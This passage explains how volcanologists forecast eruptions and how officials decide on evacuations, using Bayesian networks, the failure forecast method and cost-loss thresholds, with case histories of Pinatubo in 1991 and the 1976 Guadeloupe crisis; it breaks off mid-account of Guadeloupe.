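Scientists can use a Bayesian belief network to handle signs that share a cause. The network is a diagram with arrows from hidden causes, such as rising magma, to the observations they produce. Scientists estimate how likely each observation would be under each cause. A computer then uses the actual observations to calculate the probability of each cause and of an eruption. If the scientists have drawn the arrows correctly, the calculation doesn't treat signs with a shared cause as independent.

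Event trees follow the order of events and are easier to explain to officials, but networks are better at combining many indirect clues about what is happening underground. Networks can also help a team decide what to measure next by showing which observation would reduce the uncertainty most. Hincks and colleagues built a network for the 1976 crisis in Guadeloupe, and its results did not strongly favor either an eruption or a quiet ending.

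Doctors can fill a network like this with statistics from many patients and can confirm the cause of an illness with a post-mortem. Volcanologists can rarely confirm what the magma did, so they depend on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments. Each expert gives a best estimate and the lowest and highest values they consider reasonable. In a widely used version, the experts also answer test questions with known answers, and those who do well get more weight in the pooled result. This limits the influence of people who are merely senior or confident.

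*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that scientists assessed the risk from Montserrat's Soufrière Hills volcano in a consistent, quantitative way for more than 17 years from 1997. One exercise there showed that pooling experts' judgments, known as elicitation, can reveal their uncertainty but can't supply knowledge that none of them has. By October 2013, the volcano had been paused since early 2010, twice as long as any earlier pause in the eruption. Sheldrake and colleagues asked experts whether the eruption would restart within a year, in one to five years, in five to thirty, or later. The experts largely agreed about the volcano's current behavior but were much less certain how to relate it to the long-term patterns of similar volcanoes.

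### Extrapolating an acceleration

Before some eruptions, earthquakes become more and more frequent or the ground moves a little farther each day. The failure forecast method uses such an acceleration to estimate a date. Barry Voight brought it to volcanology in the late 1980s from research on landslides, since a slope also tends to creep faster before it gives way. The method assumes that the rate R of a signal, such as the number of earthquakes per day, grows like this:

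dR/dt = A × R^α

The left side is how quickly the rate is increasing, and A and α (alpha) are constants that scientists fit to the data. When α is 2, a common assumption, the inverse of the rate falls in a straight line:

1/R = A × (T − t)

Here t is the current time and T is the time when the line reaches zero. At T the rate would be infinite, which is impossible, so the rock should have failed by then.

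Suppose a volcano has 10 earthquakes on day 0 and 20 on day 10. The inverse rate has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, so at the same pace it should reach zero on day 20. If there had been 16 earthquakes on day 10, the forecast would move to about day 27, although a difference of four earthquakes could easily be chance. More observations make the forecast steadier, but the earthquake rate rises fastest near the end, so the forecast tends to become precise only when little time is left.

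Before Voight published his equation, scientists used accelerations of this kind to make accurate forecasts at Mount St. Helens in the 1980s. But Newhall and Hoblitt warn that the clearest signs usually appear only hours before an eruption, and that irregular behavior makes forecasts from patterns much less certain. Researchers have since applied a Bayesian version of Voight's method at Colima in Mexico, Piton de la Fournaise on the island of Réunion, and Merapi. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, the developers of this version acknowledge that it helps only if the acceleration lasts long enough to organize an evacuation.

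The method also fails when the volcano doesn't accelerate steadily. At Whakaari in 2019, earthquake activity declined a week before the eruption, whereas the equation assumes that it accelerates. T is also only the predicted time at which rock breaks, and the magma may still stall afterward. Many published successes are fits to data from past eruptions, so they reveal little about how often a similar acceleration ends without an eruption.

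### When evacuation is worth its cost

Once scientists have a probability, officials need to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Suppose an evacuation costs C, and being caught by an eruption without one costs L. Evacuating costs C whether or not the volcano erupts. Staying costs L with probability p, so its expected cost is p × L. Evacuating is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which means when

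p > C/L

The cost-loss threshold is the eruption probability above which an evacuation is worth its cost. It equals the cost of evacuating one person divided by the expected loss if that person stays and the volcano erupts. As an invented example, suppose an evacuation costs 3,000 per person, society values preventing a death at 3 million, and people who stay have a 10% chance of dying if the volcano erupts. The expected loss per person in an eruption is 300,000, so the threshold is 3,000 divided by 300,000, or 1%. If the evacuation costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to 10%.

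The number of people cancels out because it multiplies both the cost and the loss, but the period still matters. If C is the cost of keeping people away for three months, p has to be the chance of an eruption during those three months. A 1% chance of an eruption tomorrow would be far more alarming than a 1% chance over three months.

The same calculation works for smaller precautions. Suppose arranging buses and shelters costs 30 per person and prevents a tenth of the expected loss by making a later evacuation faster.

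| Measure | Cost per person | Loss it prevents per person if the volcano erupts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange buses and shelters | 30 | 30,000 | 0.1% |
| Evacuate | 3,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| Evacuate at ten times the cost | 30,000 | 300,000 | 10% |

Low-cost preparations should start at low alert levels, with evacuation reserved for high ones. Marzocchi and Woo suggest putting emergency services on standby, requisitioning extra buses and shutting down dangerous industrial systems while the probability of an eruption is still low. Papale adds that a large city can't go straight from doing nothing to evacuating. It has to prepare as the crisis develops so that it is ready when the order comes.

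Marzocchi and Woo calculate that an evacuation around Vesuvius is justified once the chance of an eruption reaches a threshold of about 10%. They estimate the cost of a three-month evacuation at 8,000 euros per person and value a life at 800,000 euros or more. They also assume that the order would save about 10% of the people in the evacuation zone if the volcano erupted. Woo (2008) had already proposed criteria based on this share, which depends on both the volcano and the residents. If many people would refuse to leave, an order saves fewer lives and the threshold goes up. The threshold is lower for frail people, who are more likely to die in an eruption, and for tourists, who can go home at little cost.

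Many volcanologists would be reluctant to call for an evacuation at a 10% chance of an eruption. During simulated crises near Naples and Auckland, some wanted to wait until an eruption was reasonably likely. Marzocchi and Woo think waiting suits scientists, who avoid blame for a false alarm, better than the people at risk. A resident may find even a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable. In the invented updating example, the starting estimate of 10% already exceeds the 1% threshold for evacuation, so correcting the later estimate from 40% to 25% wouldn't change the decision, though it would if the threshold were 30%.

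### Where to evacuate, and whether to wait

At a caldera such as Campi Flegrei, nobody knows where the next vent will open. Marzocchi and Woo divide the area into squares one kilometer across and estimate the chance that a pyroclastic flow will reach each one. They assume a flow would kill everyone still in a square it reached, so the threshold for evacuating a square is only 1%. In their hypothetical example, the signs of unrest are concentrated beneath Monte Nuovo, and the squares above 1% form an evacuation zone that would not have been apparent from a map of past activity alone.

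Small settings in the model can have absurd results. Auckland, a city of 1.6 million people, is built on a field of small volcanoes, and the next eruption could happen anywhere in it. When BET_EF estimates the location, it gives monitoring data at most half the weight and background knowledge the rest. Wild and colleagues explain that if the background is uniform, every place gets about a 4.7% chance that a new vent will open within five kilometers if an eruption occurs, wherever the earthquakes are. Once the chance of an eruption somewhere in the field reaches about 31%, every location is above their evacuation threshold of 1.43%, and the program would recommend evacuating the whole field. They propose increasing the weight on monitoring as unrest grows. This produced suitable zones in a test on simulated data, but they say the approach needs more work before anyone uses it in a crisis.

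Marzocchi and Woo also use the threshold to argue against a larger evacuation zone at Vesuvius. Some volcanologists want the emergency plan to allow for an eruption as large as the one that destroyed Pompeii. But only about one in ten major eruptions there would be that large, so even if a major eruption were certain, the outer zone would face only about a 10% chance of one that size. Evacuating it would be worthwhile only if the order would save the lives of more than 10% of its residents, which Marzocchi and Woo consider unlikely. This is a reasonable argument against evacuating the outer zone automatically, though it depends on rough estimates. It is a weaker argument against planning for an evacuation there, since a plan costs far less than an evacuation.

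Even when the probability is above the threshold, officials may want to wait for the next bulletin in case the danger has peaked. Marzocchi and Woo compare the cost of evacuating unnecessarily with the number of people a delay would leave behind. If the cost-loss ratio is 10% and the threat is equally likely to grow or shrink, they would evacuate immediately if waiting would leave more than an additional 10% of residents in the zone. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might leave that many behind. In their formula, a growing threat always ends in an eruption, which biases the result toward early evacuation.

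Bebbington and Zitikis later revised the rule to include the time an evacuation takes and how the probability of an eruption may change in the meantime. Papale reports that when they applied it to a reconstruction of the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, the threshold was 13% lower and the evacuation order would have come six days earlier. In a real crisis, nobody knows how much time is left before an eruption, so the best moment to leave would be much less clear.

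### Objections to the rule

Marzocchi and Woo argue that governments already put a price on a life indirectly, though many people dislike the idea. Italy offered families 30,000 euros to move away from Vesuvius, or about 8,600 euros per person. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied that preventing one death was worth about 860,000 euros. Stating such a value openly is better than leaving it hidden in a decision. But officials still have to choose it, and their choice directly changes who gets an evacuation order.

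The cost side also leaves out some harms, and Wild and colleagues mention the stress of displacement and the damage to the wider economy when an evacuation cuts off factories or their workers. Marzocchi and Woo argue that food or living allowances lower the threshold by reducing the cost to evacuees. That is hard to accept if C is meant to be the cost to society, because allowances shift that cost from evacuees to the government. Allowances can still lower the threshold by persuading more people to leave.

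Another objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. Newhall and Hoblitt tested this by pushing their assumptions up or down, which changed the results by more than a factor of ten. When they kept to assumptions they thought likely, the results usually stayed within a factor of ten. An estimate of 3% might mean about 1% to 10%, so it can't settle whether to evacuate when the threshold is 5%. It is still good enough to rule out an evacuation when the threshold is 50%, or to support one when the threshold is 0.5%. At Mount St. Helens, geologists hesitated to give numbers. Loggers and safety officials told them that uncertain estimates were fine, because without them the loggers and officials would have to make worse guesses themselves.

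False alarms are a harder problem. An official who always evacuates at exactly 10% should expect about nine evacuations without an eruption for every one with it, even if the probability estimates are accurate. Residents may stop cooperating long before there have been enough evacuations for that average to hold. At Tungurahua in Ecuador in 1999, volcanologists chose to give an early alert and lose some credibility. People later returned home, and Newhall and Hoblitt thought such residents were unlikely to leave again even if the signs got worse. Marzocchi and Woo recommend public education, but officials should also count the loss of trust as part of C, which would raise the threshold.

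Officials and scientists may also worry about ending up in court. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila. An appeals court acquitted the scientists two years later. A numerical threshold could make officials feel more exposed, since anyone could check afterward whether they had followed it. Marzocchi and Woo see the written record as protection, because an inquiry can use it to judge the decision by what people knew at the time. In an earlier paper, *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007), they proposed setting the rules while the volcano is quiet, so that others can examine them before anyone is under pressure. That would protect an official who follows the rules, but an official who departs from them for a good reason would have more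 to explain, so the rules need to include who may override them.

### Who should set the threshold?

Papale wants scientists to give probabilities instead of alert levels. He argues that nothing inside a volcano corresponds to the steps of an alert scale, which matter only because people act on them. He concludes that a scientist who raises the level triggers those actions, and so makes a decision for society without the expertise or mandate to do so. In his system, officials could keep alert levels but would define each one as the probability at which they take particular measures. Papale makes exceptions for aviation, where speed matters most, and for places where precautions are cheap.

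The cost-loss rule fits this division well because scientists can estimate p and officials can work out C/L without needing each other's expertise. It would also relieve pressure on the New Zealand scientists who held back votes for a higher alert level because they feared the response.

Fearnley and Beaven reply that nobody can separate the two roles so neatly. Officials will use a forecast only if they find it credible, relevant to their problem and legitimate, and that takes regular two-way conversation. The rule partly supports their view, because before scientists can calculate p, someone has to decide whether it means any eruption or a pyroclastic flow reaching a certain town, and over what period. Those choices depend on how long an evacuation takes and whom it is meant to protect. Papale also wants scientists and officials to build a working relationship well before a crisis, so he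 and Fearnley and Beaven disagree less than it first appears. Scientists and officials can choose the event and the period together, while scientists still estimate the probability and officials still set the threshold.

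## How did staged warnings work at Mount Pinatubo in 1991?

Mount Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had been quiet for about 500 years before 1991, and many of the people around it didn't know it was a volcano. About 20,000 Aetas, an indigenous people, lived on and near the mountain, and nearly a million people lived in the surrounding lowlands. The United States had two large military bases nearby, Clark Air Base to the east and Subic Bay Naval Station to the southwest. On June 15, 1991, Pinatubo produced one of the three largest eruptions of the twentieth century. By then more than 60,000 people had left, mostly because PHIVOLCS and the USGS had warned them.

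Most of the evidence about these warnings comes from the scientists who issued them. Many of their accounts appeared in *FIRE and MUD* (1996), a volume on the eruption. They were judging their own work, but they wrote frankly about what went wrong.

### The first reports

On July 16, 1990, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck about 100 kilometers northeast of Pinatubo. In early August, Aetas led by Sister Emma Fondevilla, a Catholic missionary, told PHIVOLCS about rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide high on the mountain. A team visited on August 5 and found steam vents and sulfur, but steam was normal there. The team blamed the landslide on aftershocks and heavy rain. The next day, PHIVOLCS wrote to the provincial governor that the events were "not related with any volcanic activity".

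Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues write in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* that the team reached this conclusion "rightly or wrongly". Residents kept feeling earthquakes for weeks. In *Overview of the Eruptions*, Wolfe and Hoblitt suspect in hindsight that magma or hot water was already disturbing the volcano, but nobody can check this because there were no instruments on the mountain at the time.

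Residents began to feel earthquakes again on March 15, 1991. On April 2, steam explosions broke out along a line of vents 1.5 kilometers long, stripped the vegetation from several square kilometers and dusted villages 10 kilometers away with ash. Fondevilla went back to PHIVOLCS within two days. Its scientists flew over the volcano and at first thought the explosions involved only hot water and steam. On April 5 they set up a seismograph, which recorded 223 earthquakes in its first 24 hours, according to Sabit, Pigtain and de la Cruz in *The West-Side Story*.

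On April 7, PHIVOLCS still couldn't tell whether an eruption was coming, but it recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometers of the summit. About 5,000 people, mostly Aetas, moved into camps. Pinatubo had no alert scale yet, so PHIVOLCS described the volcano only as "unstable" in its daily bulletins.

PHIVOLCS also asked for American help, because most of its staff and instruments were committed to Taal, a volcano that was also restless. The USGS had a crisis team with equipment ready to ship, but the team couldn't go without approval from USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Some USAID officials suspected that the USGS wanted to do research with aid money, and changing their minds took two weeks and the US ambassador's intervention. The first three American scientists arrived on April 23. They and their PHIVOLCS colleagues set up an observatory at Clark, where the US Air Force offered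 them helicopters.

### Earthquakes and gas in May

The joint team first had to work out whether the unrest was hydrothermal, tectonic or magmatic. By May 7 it had enough seismometers to locate the earthquakes. At least three-quarters of them came from a cluster about five kilometers northwest of the summit, beneath an area of young faults. Most were too deep for hot water to have caused them, but ordinary faulting was a serious possibility. *Precursory Seismicity and Forecasting of the June 15, 1991, Eruption*, by Harlow, Power and colleagues, cites a study of 35 destructive shallow earthquakes along Central America's volcanic chain, only two of which were associated with eruptions.

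Gas measurements led the scientists to conclude that magma was the likely cause of the unrest. They could not borrow a suitable plane, so they took their first SO2 reading on May 13 from an Air Force helicopter, whose rotor interfered with the instrument. They estimated about 500 tonnes a day, which was far too much for a tectonic cause and made a purely hydrothermal one unlikely. Six days later, an overseas colleague who had analyzed some of the early earthquake records faxed his opinion that "the swarm itself is not very dangerous, although close watching is necessary". The team set his opinion aside because of the gas reading. Punongbayan and colleagues think the fax could have been disastrous if earthquakes had been the only evidence, because people in the Philippines often defer to foreign experts.

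SO2 output reached about 5,000 tonnes a day on May 28, ten times the first reading. Individual readings could be off by 50 to 100% in light winds, according to *Monitoring Sulfur Dioxide Emission at Mount Pinatubo*, by Daag, Tubianosa and colleagues, but that error is too small to explain a tenfold rise over two weeks. The scientists concluded that magma was rising. They later recognized that groundwater boiling away could also have let more gas escape.

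Then the output fell to 1,760 tonnes on May 30 and 260 on June 5. The team suspected that the magma had sealed itself in and that pressure was building underneath, though the drop could also have meant that the magma had stalled.

The scientists found no such hint in the earthquakes. Through the end of May, the number of earthquakes fluctuated around a steady average, and the scientists couldn't distinguish them from the swarms at Rabaul, Campi Flegrei and California's Long Valley caldera, which had all been restless for months or years without erupting. After two months of monitoring, they knew that magma was involved but not whether it would erupt. Harlow and colleagues recall that they put the chance of an eruption at "very roughly" 50%. Later surveys of volcanic unrest found about the same average.

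The scientists at Clark also didn't recognize one clue until after the eruption. White reports in *Precursory Deep Long-Period Earthquakes at Mount Pinatubo* that about 600 long-period earthquakes occurred deep beneath the volcano between May 26 and June 8, more than scientists had previously reported from all similar volcanoes combined. White connects them to fresh basalt, a hotter magma that triggered the eruption when it pushed into the reservoir from below. The scientists missed the earthquakes because their software was limited and they had little time to analyze the recordings.

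### The five levels

PHIVOLCS introduced an alert scale for Pinatubo on May 13, the day of the first gas measurement. The team had no record of what had preceded the volcano's earlier eruptions, and nobody had monitored the buildup to an eruption as large as those. The team therefore decided to rank the unrest rather than promise a prediction.

| Alert level | Criteria | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
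| No alert | Quiet, at background | No eruption in the foreseeable future |
| 1 | Weak earthquakes or other unrest | Magma, faults or hot water may be the cause; no eruption is imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with good evidence that magma is involved | Magma has probably intruded and could eventually erupt |
| 3 | Fairly strong and growing unrest, with many shallow earthquakes, accelerating ground deformation, and more steam and gas | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if the trend continues |
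| 4 | Intense unrest, with continuous tremor or many long-period earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

The criteria contained no numbers, so the scientists had to judge what counted as "moderate" or "intense". Only the director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, could set the level. This mattered because his scientists were working on both sides of the volcano and in Quezon City, and didn't always have the same information. The scheme also had rules for lowering the level, in case the volcano went quiet just before erupting.

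The time windows were meant to show how much safety margin was left. Newhall later explained the reasoning to Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, who quote it in *People's Response to Eruption Warning*. At Level 2, the scientists thought an eruption within two weeks was unlikely. At Level 3, they could no longer say that, but still thought an eruption within 24 hours was unlikely. At Level 4, they could offer no reassurance.

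Journalists and the public first took the alert-level wording "possible within 2 weeks" to mean that the volcano would erupt two weeks later. After the scientists explained it, many people instead thought an eruption was certain within the two weeks. Punongbayan and colleagues think the Filipino phrase for "might occur" would have been clearer than the English "possible". It would probably have helped, but in any language people can easily mistake a warning with a deadline for a prediction.

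Even officials who missed these subtleties understood that Level 3 was worse than Level 2 and called for urgent preparation, and that people near the volcano should leave at Level 4. Civil defense offices and both American bases began writing contingency plans loosely tied to the levels. The scheme's greatest benefit was probably that it got people planning while the scientists still thought the odds of an eruption were about even.

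### The probability tree and the worst-case map

On May 17 the team showed a probability tree to the head of the national Office of Civil Defense and the commanders at Clark. It covered the danger of pyroclastic flows over the following year on the east side of the volcano, where the base was. The tree branched first on the cause of the unrest, then on whether the magma would erupt, how large the eruption would be, whether the flows would go only north and west or in all directions, and how far they would reach. The scientists estimated the probability of each branch from the signs at Pinatubo and their experience at other volcanoes. They told the officials that the numbers were very uncertain and would change.

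The event tree clearly showed which steps the scientists were least sure about. But Punongbayan and colleagues admit that it was too technical for most people, and that its percentages made subjective estimates look firmer than they were. The officials' questions suggested that they understood it. The scientists never found out whether anyone used it to make a decision, so Pinatubo is weak evidence that event trees improve decisions.

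The hazard map had a more visible effect. To make it, the scientists did an hour or two of fieldwork a day between monitoring and meetings. They found some of the old pyroclastic flow deposits by looking for sacks of pumice that local miners had left beside the road. Charcoal from the deposits gave five new dates, and geologists already had three. The eight dates suggested that Pinatubo erupted every 500 to 1,000 years and had last erupted about 500 years ago.

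The team didn't have time to map each eruption separately, so they combined the deposits into a single "worst case" and added a buffer one to two kilometers wide. They worried that this would overstate the danger, but every past eruption they could recognize had been large. During May they often told officials that they didn't know whether Pinatubo would erupt, but that any eruption would almost certainly be big.

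From May 23 they distributed the map to provincial officials as a photocopied sketch with question marks on it. President Corazon Aquino and her cabinet received a cleaner version the same day. That version limited the danger from falling ash to two areas downwind in the prevailing winds, while the sketch showed ash everywhere. The winds during the eruptions differed from the prevailing pattern, and many people surprised by ash decided that the map had been wrong.

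The map showed Clark at the edge of the zone that pyroclastic flows could reach, which got the Air Force's attention. Many other people remained skeptical, and some thought the scientists were looking for headlines, working for the American military or trying to grab land. The team's best answer was a video by the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft that showed what pyroclastic flows, mudflows and ash do to people and houses. The team gave out about 50 copies, but it was afraid of exaggerating and didn't seek to broadcast the video as the danger grew, which the scientists later regretted.

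Officials based the evacuation zones mainly on circles around the summit. A regional civil defense director told the scientists that a circle drawn with a pencil on a string would be the easiest zone to understand. Circles were also easy to enlarge. However, using them meant that some people left unnecessarily and took up vehicles that others in greater danger needed.

### From Level 2 to Level 5

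The unrest finally changed on June 1, when the total energy of the earthquakes began to climb and more of them came from directly beneath the summit. The next day Hoblitt objected that the alert scheme made no allowance for an eruption with little or no warning beyond the signs the team had already seen. The scheme worked only if the unrest kept growing step by step and left time to announce each level.

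On the evening of June 3, the scientists discussed raising the alert to Level 3. The volcano was emitting more ash, and its SO2 output had been very high in late May. But they had watched the activity fluctuate for weeks, so they decided to wait and see whether the ash became more persistent and the earthquakes shallower. The delay was only two days, but the first large explosion came nine days after the discussion, and Punongbayan and colleagues describe the preparations as "barely one step ahead" of the volcano.

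| Level and date | Main evidence | Evacuation radius | People moved | Time before the first large explosion and the climax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, May 13 | Persistent earthquakes, SO2 output, risk of more steam explosions | 10 km | About 5,000, since April | 30 and 33 days |
| 3, June 5 | More earthquakes, sudden fall in SO2, more ash, false report of a lava spine | 10 km | About 10,000, some for the second time | 7 and 10 days |
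| 4, June 7 | Intense swarm of shallow earthquakes, swelling ground | 20 km on the west side | No separate count | 5 and 8 days |
| 5, June 9 | Ash clouds that observers mistook for pyroclastic flows | 20 km on all sides | About 25,000 in total | 3 and 6 days |

The scientists declared Level 4 on June 7, although they had not yet noticed any long-period earthquakes near the surface, one of the criteria for that level. They relied on the earthquake swarm beneath the summit and on a tiltmeter that showed the ground swelling. The next morning, observers saw a small lava dome, a mound of stiff lava, which confirmed that magma had reached the surface.

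The dome also exposed a flaw in the scheme's wording. A growing dome is technically an eruption, so the level should already have been 5. The team had meant Level 5 for large explosions but left out that condition to keep the table simple.

The earthquakes nearly stopped for more than a day after the dome appeared. Some scientists thought they had overreacted, while others were confident the activity would return. The 24 hours passed without an explosion, and journalists complained that the "prediction" had failed. One military commander had thought Level 4 meant he had exactly 24 hours to evacuate Clark.

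On the afternoon of June 9, PHIVOLCS scientists west of the volcano saw billowing ash clouds travel four to five kilometers down its slopes. They reported pyroclastic flows, and Punongbayan raised the level to 5. Later flights showed that the clouds had moved slowly and left only a thin layer of ash. An earlier report of a lava spine, which had contributed to Level 3, was also false. Both mistakes helped because they got people out sooner. In his slides *The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo and its muddy aftermath*, Newhall calls Level 5 "premature, but helpful!" The same mistakes would have been embarrassing if the volcano had then gone quiet.

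On June 10 the Air Force moved about 14,500 people from Clark to Subic Bay and left around 1,500 behind to guard and maintain the base. The mayor of neighboring Angeles City accused the Americans of "causing panic". The same day, the scientists moved their observatory five kilometers farther from the volcano for safety. Newhall thinks this also helped convince Air Force officials that the danger was real.

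That day's SO2 reading was off the scale, at more than 13,000 tonnes. The scientists rated the chances of three scenarios in words instead of percentages. They gave a "high" probability to a big explosive eruption with pyroclastic flows only to the northwest, and a "moderate" one to an even larger eruption that would also send flows east. The third scenario, also "moderate", was weeks or even years of dome growth and small explosions before any large eruption. So even at Level 5, two days before the first big explosion, they thought they might have to keep people away for a very long time.

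### The eruptions and the time windows

The first large explosion came at 8:51 a.m. on June 12 and sent ash at least 19 kilometers high. Background tremor had been increasing for two days, with a strong burst during the night, but the only new sign immediately before the explosion was ten minutes of weak tremor. Hoblitt had been right that the final step could come almost without warning. The explosion did little harm because the scientists had raised the alert level days earlier and most people near the volcano had already left.

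The explosion, visible for miles in clear weather, persuaded many of the remaining skeptics. Wolfe and Hoblitt report that officials extended the evacuation to 30 kilometers that day and that the number of evacuees reached at least 58,000, but Punongbayan and colleagues date the 30-kilometer recommendation to June 14.

For about a day, the team could forecast individual explosions. Swarms of long-period earthquakes lasting two to four hours preceded the next two explosions, and the scientists issued a specific warning each time. When the earthquakes resumed on the evening of June 13, they warned again, but no explosion followed that night. The next one came early the following afternoon and was smaller than they had expected. By then the earthquakes had grown much stronger, and the scientists kept warning that the largest eruption was still to come.

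More than a dozen further explosions followed, at shorter and shorter intervals. At dawn on June 15, the team at Clark saw ash clouds rushing down the volcano in all directions. The scientists left the base and returned a few hours later. The climactic eruption began at 1:42 p.m. and lasted about nine hours. By 2:30 it had knocked out every seismometer but one, and at about 3 p.m. the scientists left again. At 8 p.m. PHIVOLCS extended the recommended evacuation to 40 kilometers, which now included Olongapo City. The city's mayor, Richard Gordon, asked geologists for advice, but they could only guess because the volcano was hidden and their instruments were gone. The earthquakes and ash eased later that evening, and Gordon decided not to evacuate the city.

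The two-week window at Level 3 fit events well, since the first large explosion came after seven days and the climax after ten. The 24-hour window at Level 4 is harder to judge. Lava reached the surface within hours, so an eruption did occur in time, but it produced only a small dome. The explosion people feared came after nearly five days, and the climax after eight. The window wasn't wrong, because Level 4 meant only that an eruption was possible within 24 hours, but it was much too narrow to be useful. PHIVOLCS later changed it to "hours to days".

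### Who received the warnings and who left

Within a month of the main eruptions, Tayag and colleagues surveyed 234 people who had lived within 40 kilometers of the summit. Of these, 71% had known before June 9 that an eruption was coming, and 82% had known before the first large explosion on June 12. About 9% knew only from what they had seen themselves, so official or secondhand warnings had not reached roughly a quarter of the residents before that explosion.

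Evacuation orders eventually reached 86% of people. Nearly all of the rest lived more than 20 kilometers from the volcano, where officials gave orders only on June 14 and 15. Some orders arrived two or more days late.

| Response to the evacuation | Share of residents |
|---|---|
| Left when and as advised | 58% |
| Left before receiving an order or without one | 11% |
| Delayed leaving | 23% |
| Sent away only some of the household, or let members return | 6% |
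| Never left | 2% |

Some people who delayed thought the eruption would be too weak to reach them. Others didn't want to leave their homes and animals, especially at harvest time, or had no transport. Some believed that their god, Apo Namalyari, would protect them. A pastor persuaded a group from the settlement of Lomboy to leave, but they decided to stay in caves overnight and go in the morning. Pyroclastic flows buried the caves that night and killed everyone inside.

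The warnings worked best in communities where LAKAS, an Aeta organization, was active. LAKAS made sure everyone heard the warnings, and people there had also seen Krafft's video. They all left promptly except one old man, who chose to die at home.

The survey could include only survivors. Tayag and colleagues consider this a minor problem because so few of the people at risk died, and they are probably right about the overall percentages. But the survey can't show how dangerous it was to delay leaving. Nearly a quarter of the residents left late and survived, partly because the largest eruption came three days after the first explosion.

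Tayag and colleagues surveyed 130 residents the following year, after a new lava dome had led PHIVOLCS to declare Level 5 again. By the day of the announcement, 94% had heard about the danger, more than in 1991. But 8% had received an order to evacuate even though they lived outside the danger zone. Some local officials had assumed that Level 5 meant another eruption like the one in 1991.

### Lives saved and lost

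Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 of those who fled escaped certain death. The USGS more cautiously estimates that the warnings saved over 5,000 lives and $250 million in property. The higher figure is close to the whole Aeta population on and near the volcano, so Punongbayan and colleagues seem to assume that nobody would have left without a warning, even after the explosions of June 12. Some people surely would have, so the lower figure is easier to defend. By either estimate, the warnings saved many times more people than the eruption killed.

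Estimates of the death toll also differ:

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Punongbayan and colleagues | 200 to 300 | The eruption: about 180 from collapsing roofs and 50 to 100 from other causes, including pyroclastic flows and mudflows |
| Newhall | About 400 | The eruption, mostly from collapsing roofs |
| Newhall | About 500 | Measles in the evacuation camps |
| Newhall | About 400 to 500 | Later mudflows |
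| USGS | More than 840 | "The eruption", mostly from collapsing roofs |

The USGS figure may include deaths in the camps, because it is close to Newhall's totals for the eruption and measles combined. The measles deaths show that evacuations can kill people too, but they weren't solely a result of the warnings. The eruption destroyed many of the evacuees' homes, so they would have needed shelter anyway.

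The main failure of the warnings was that few of them mentioned that roofs might collapse under the ash. Typhoon Yunya reached Luzon on the day of the eruption's climax. Its winds spread ash in every direction, and its rain made the ash much heavier. The scientists had warned on June 14 that the storm would scatter the ash, but Punongbayan and colleagues admit that they had treated falling ash as a nuisance rather than as deadly. The alert levels did not help, because they described how close an eruption was and not what it would do. Warnings about ash also failed to protect aircraft far away.

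### How the effort could have failed

In *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, written thirty years later, Newhall describes many points at which the effort could have failed. Fondevilla and the Aetas might not have gone to Manila so quickly. Taal might have erupted first and occupied all of PHIVOLCS. The guerrillas who controlled the upper slopes might have stopped the fieldwork, or the dispute over the future of the American bases might have turned the scientists into political pawns. The team might have dismissed the earthquakes as tectonic, or relaxed when the SO2 fell.

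He gives much of the credit to Punongbayan. The scientists in the field were still arguing about what the signs meant, and some were uneasy about how confident their director sounded in public. Punongbayan knew that Filipinos expected scientists to have an answer, so he glossed over the uncertainty and kept his advice simple. If he had waited for better evidence, his warnings would have come too late. He also took a personal risk, because a Philippine weather forecaster had lost his job over a smaller mistake.

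The volcano's behavior did the most to make the staged warnings work. The clearest signs appeared over about ten days in early June, and each was stronger than the last except during a brief lull after the dome appeared. The dome and the explosions of June 12 to 14 gave people visible proof that the scientists were right while there was still time to leave. Newhall is sure that more Aetas would have died if Pinatubo had gone straight to its largest eruption, because evacuations continued until early on June 15.

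The close match between the worst-case map and the 1991 pyroclastic flows was also partly luck, because the eruption was one of Pinatubo's smaller ones. Later fieldwork showed that the map's "worst case" was too small. An eruption about 5,000 years ago left roughly twice as much material as the one in 1991, and another about 81,000 years ago left several times as much. Newhall thinks a repeat of either might have killed as many as several hundred thousand people.

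The alert scheme gave officials something to plan around and turned the scientists' growing concern into orders to leave. Its criteria were too vague to determine when to raise the level, but the scientists made up for this with good judgment. They waited on June 3 despite worrying signs, raised the alert to Level 4 on June 7 although one of its main criteria hadn't been met, and reached Level 5 through a mistake. The steady escalation made up for some of the mistakes.

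Newhall believes that until the end of May, the magma could still have stalled underground. If it had, PHIVOLCS would have kept thousands of people in camps for two months for an eruption that never came, based on the same evidence and reasoning.

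## Was the 1976 evacuation in Guadeloupe a mistake?

In August 1976, officials in Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean, evacuated more than 70,000 people from the area around the volcano La Soufrière because they feared a magmatic eruption. Many stayed away for months. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions, but no new magma reached the surface and nobody died. Many residents still think the evacuation was unnecessary.

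The forecast, the decision to evacuate and the length of the evacuation need to be judged separately, because a badly overconfident forecast can still lead to a sensible decision, and a sensible evacuation can last too long.

### A year of earthquakes

About 75,000 people lived around La Soufrière, which had last erupted magma in about 1530. The observatory was rudimentary, according to *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008). People still remembered the 1902 eruption of Mont Pelée on nearby Martinique, which destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre, and because of it most scientists in 1976 assumed that the most violent explosion would come near the start of an eruption. *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) cites 16 eruptions at comparable Caribbean volcanoes. Five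 produced pyroclastic flows, in at least two cases within two days of the start.

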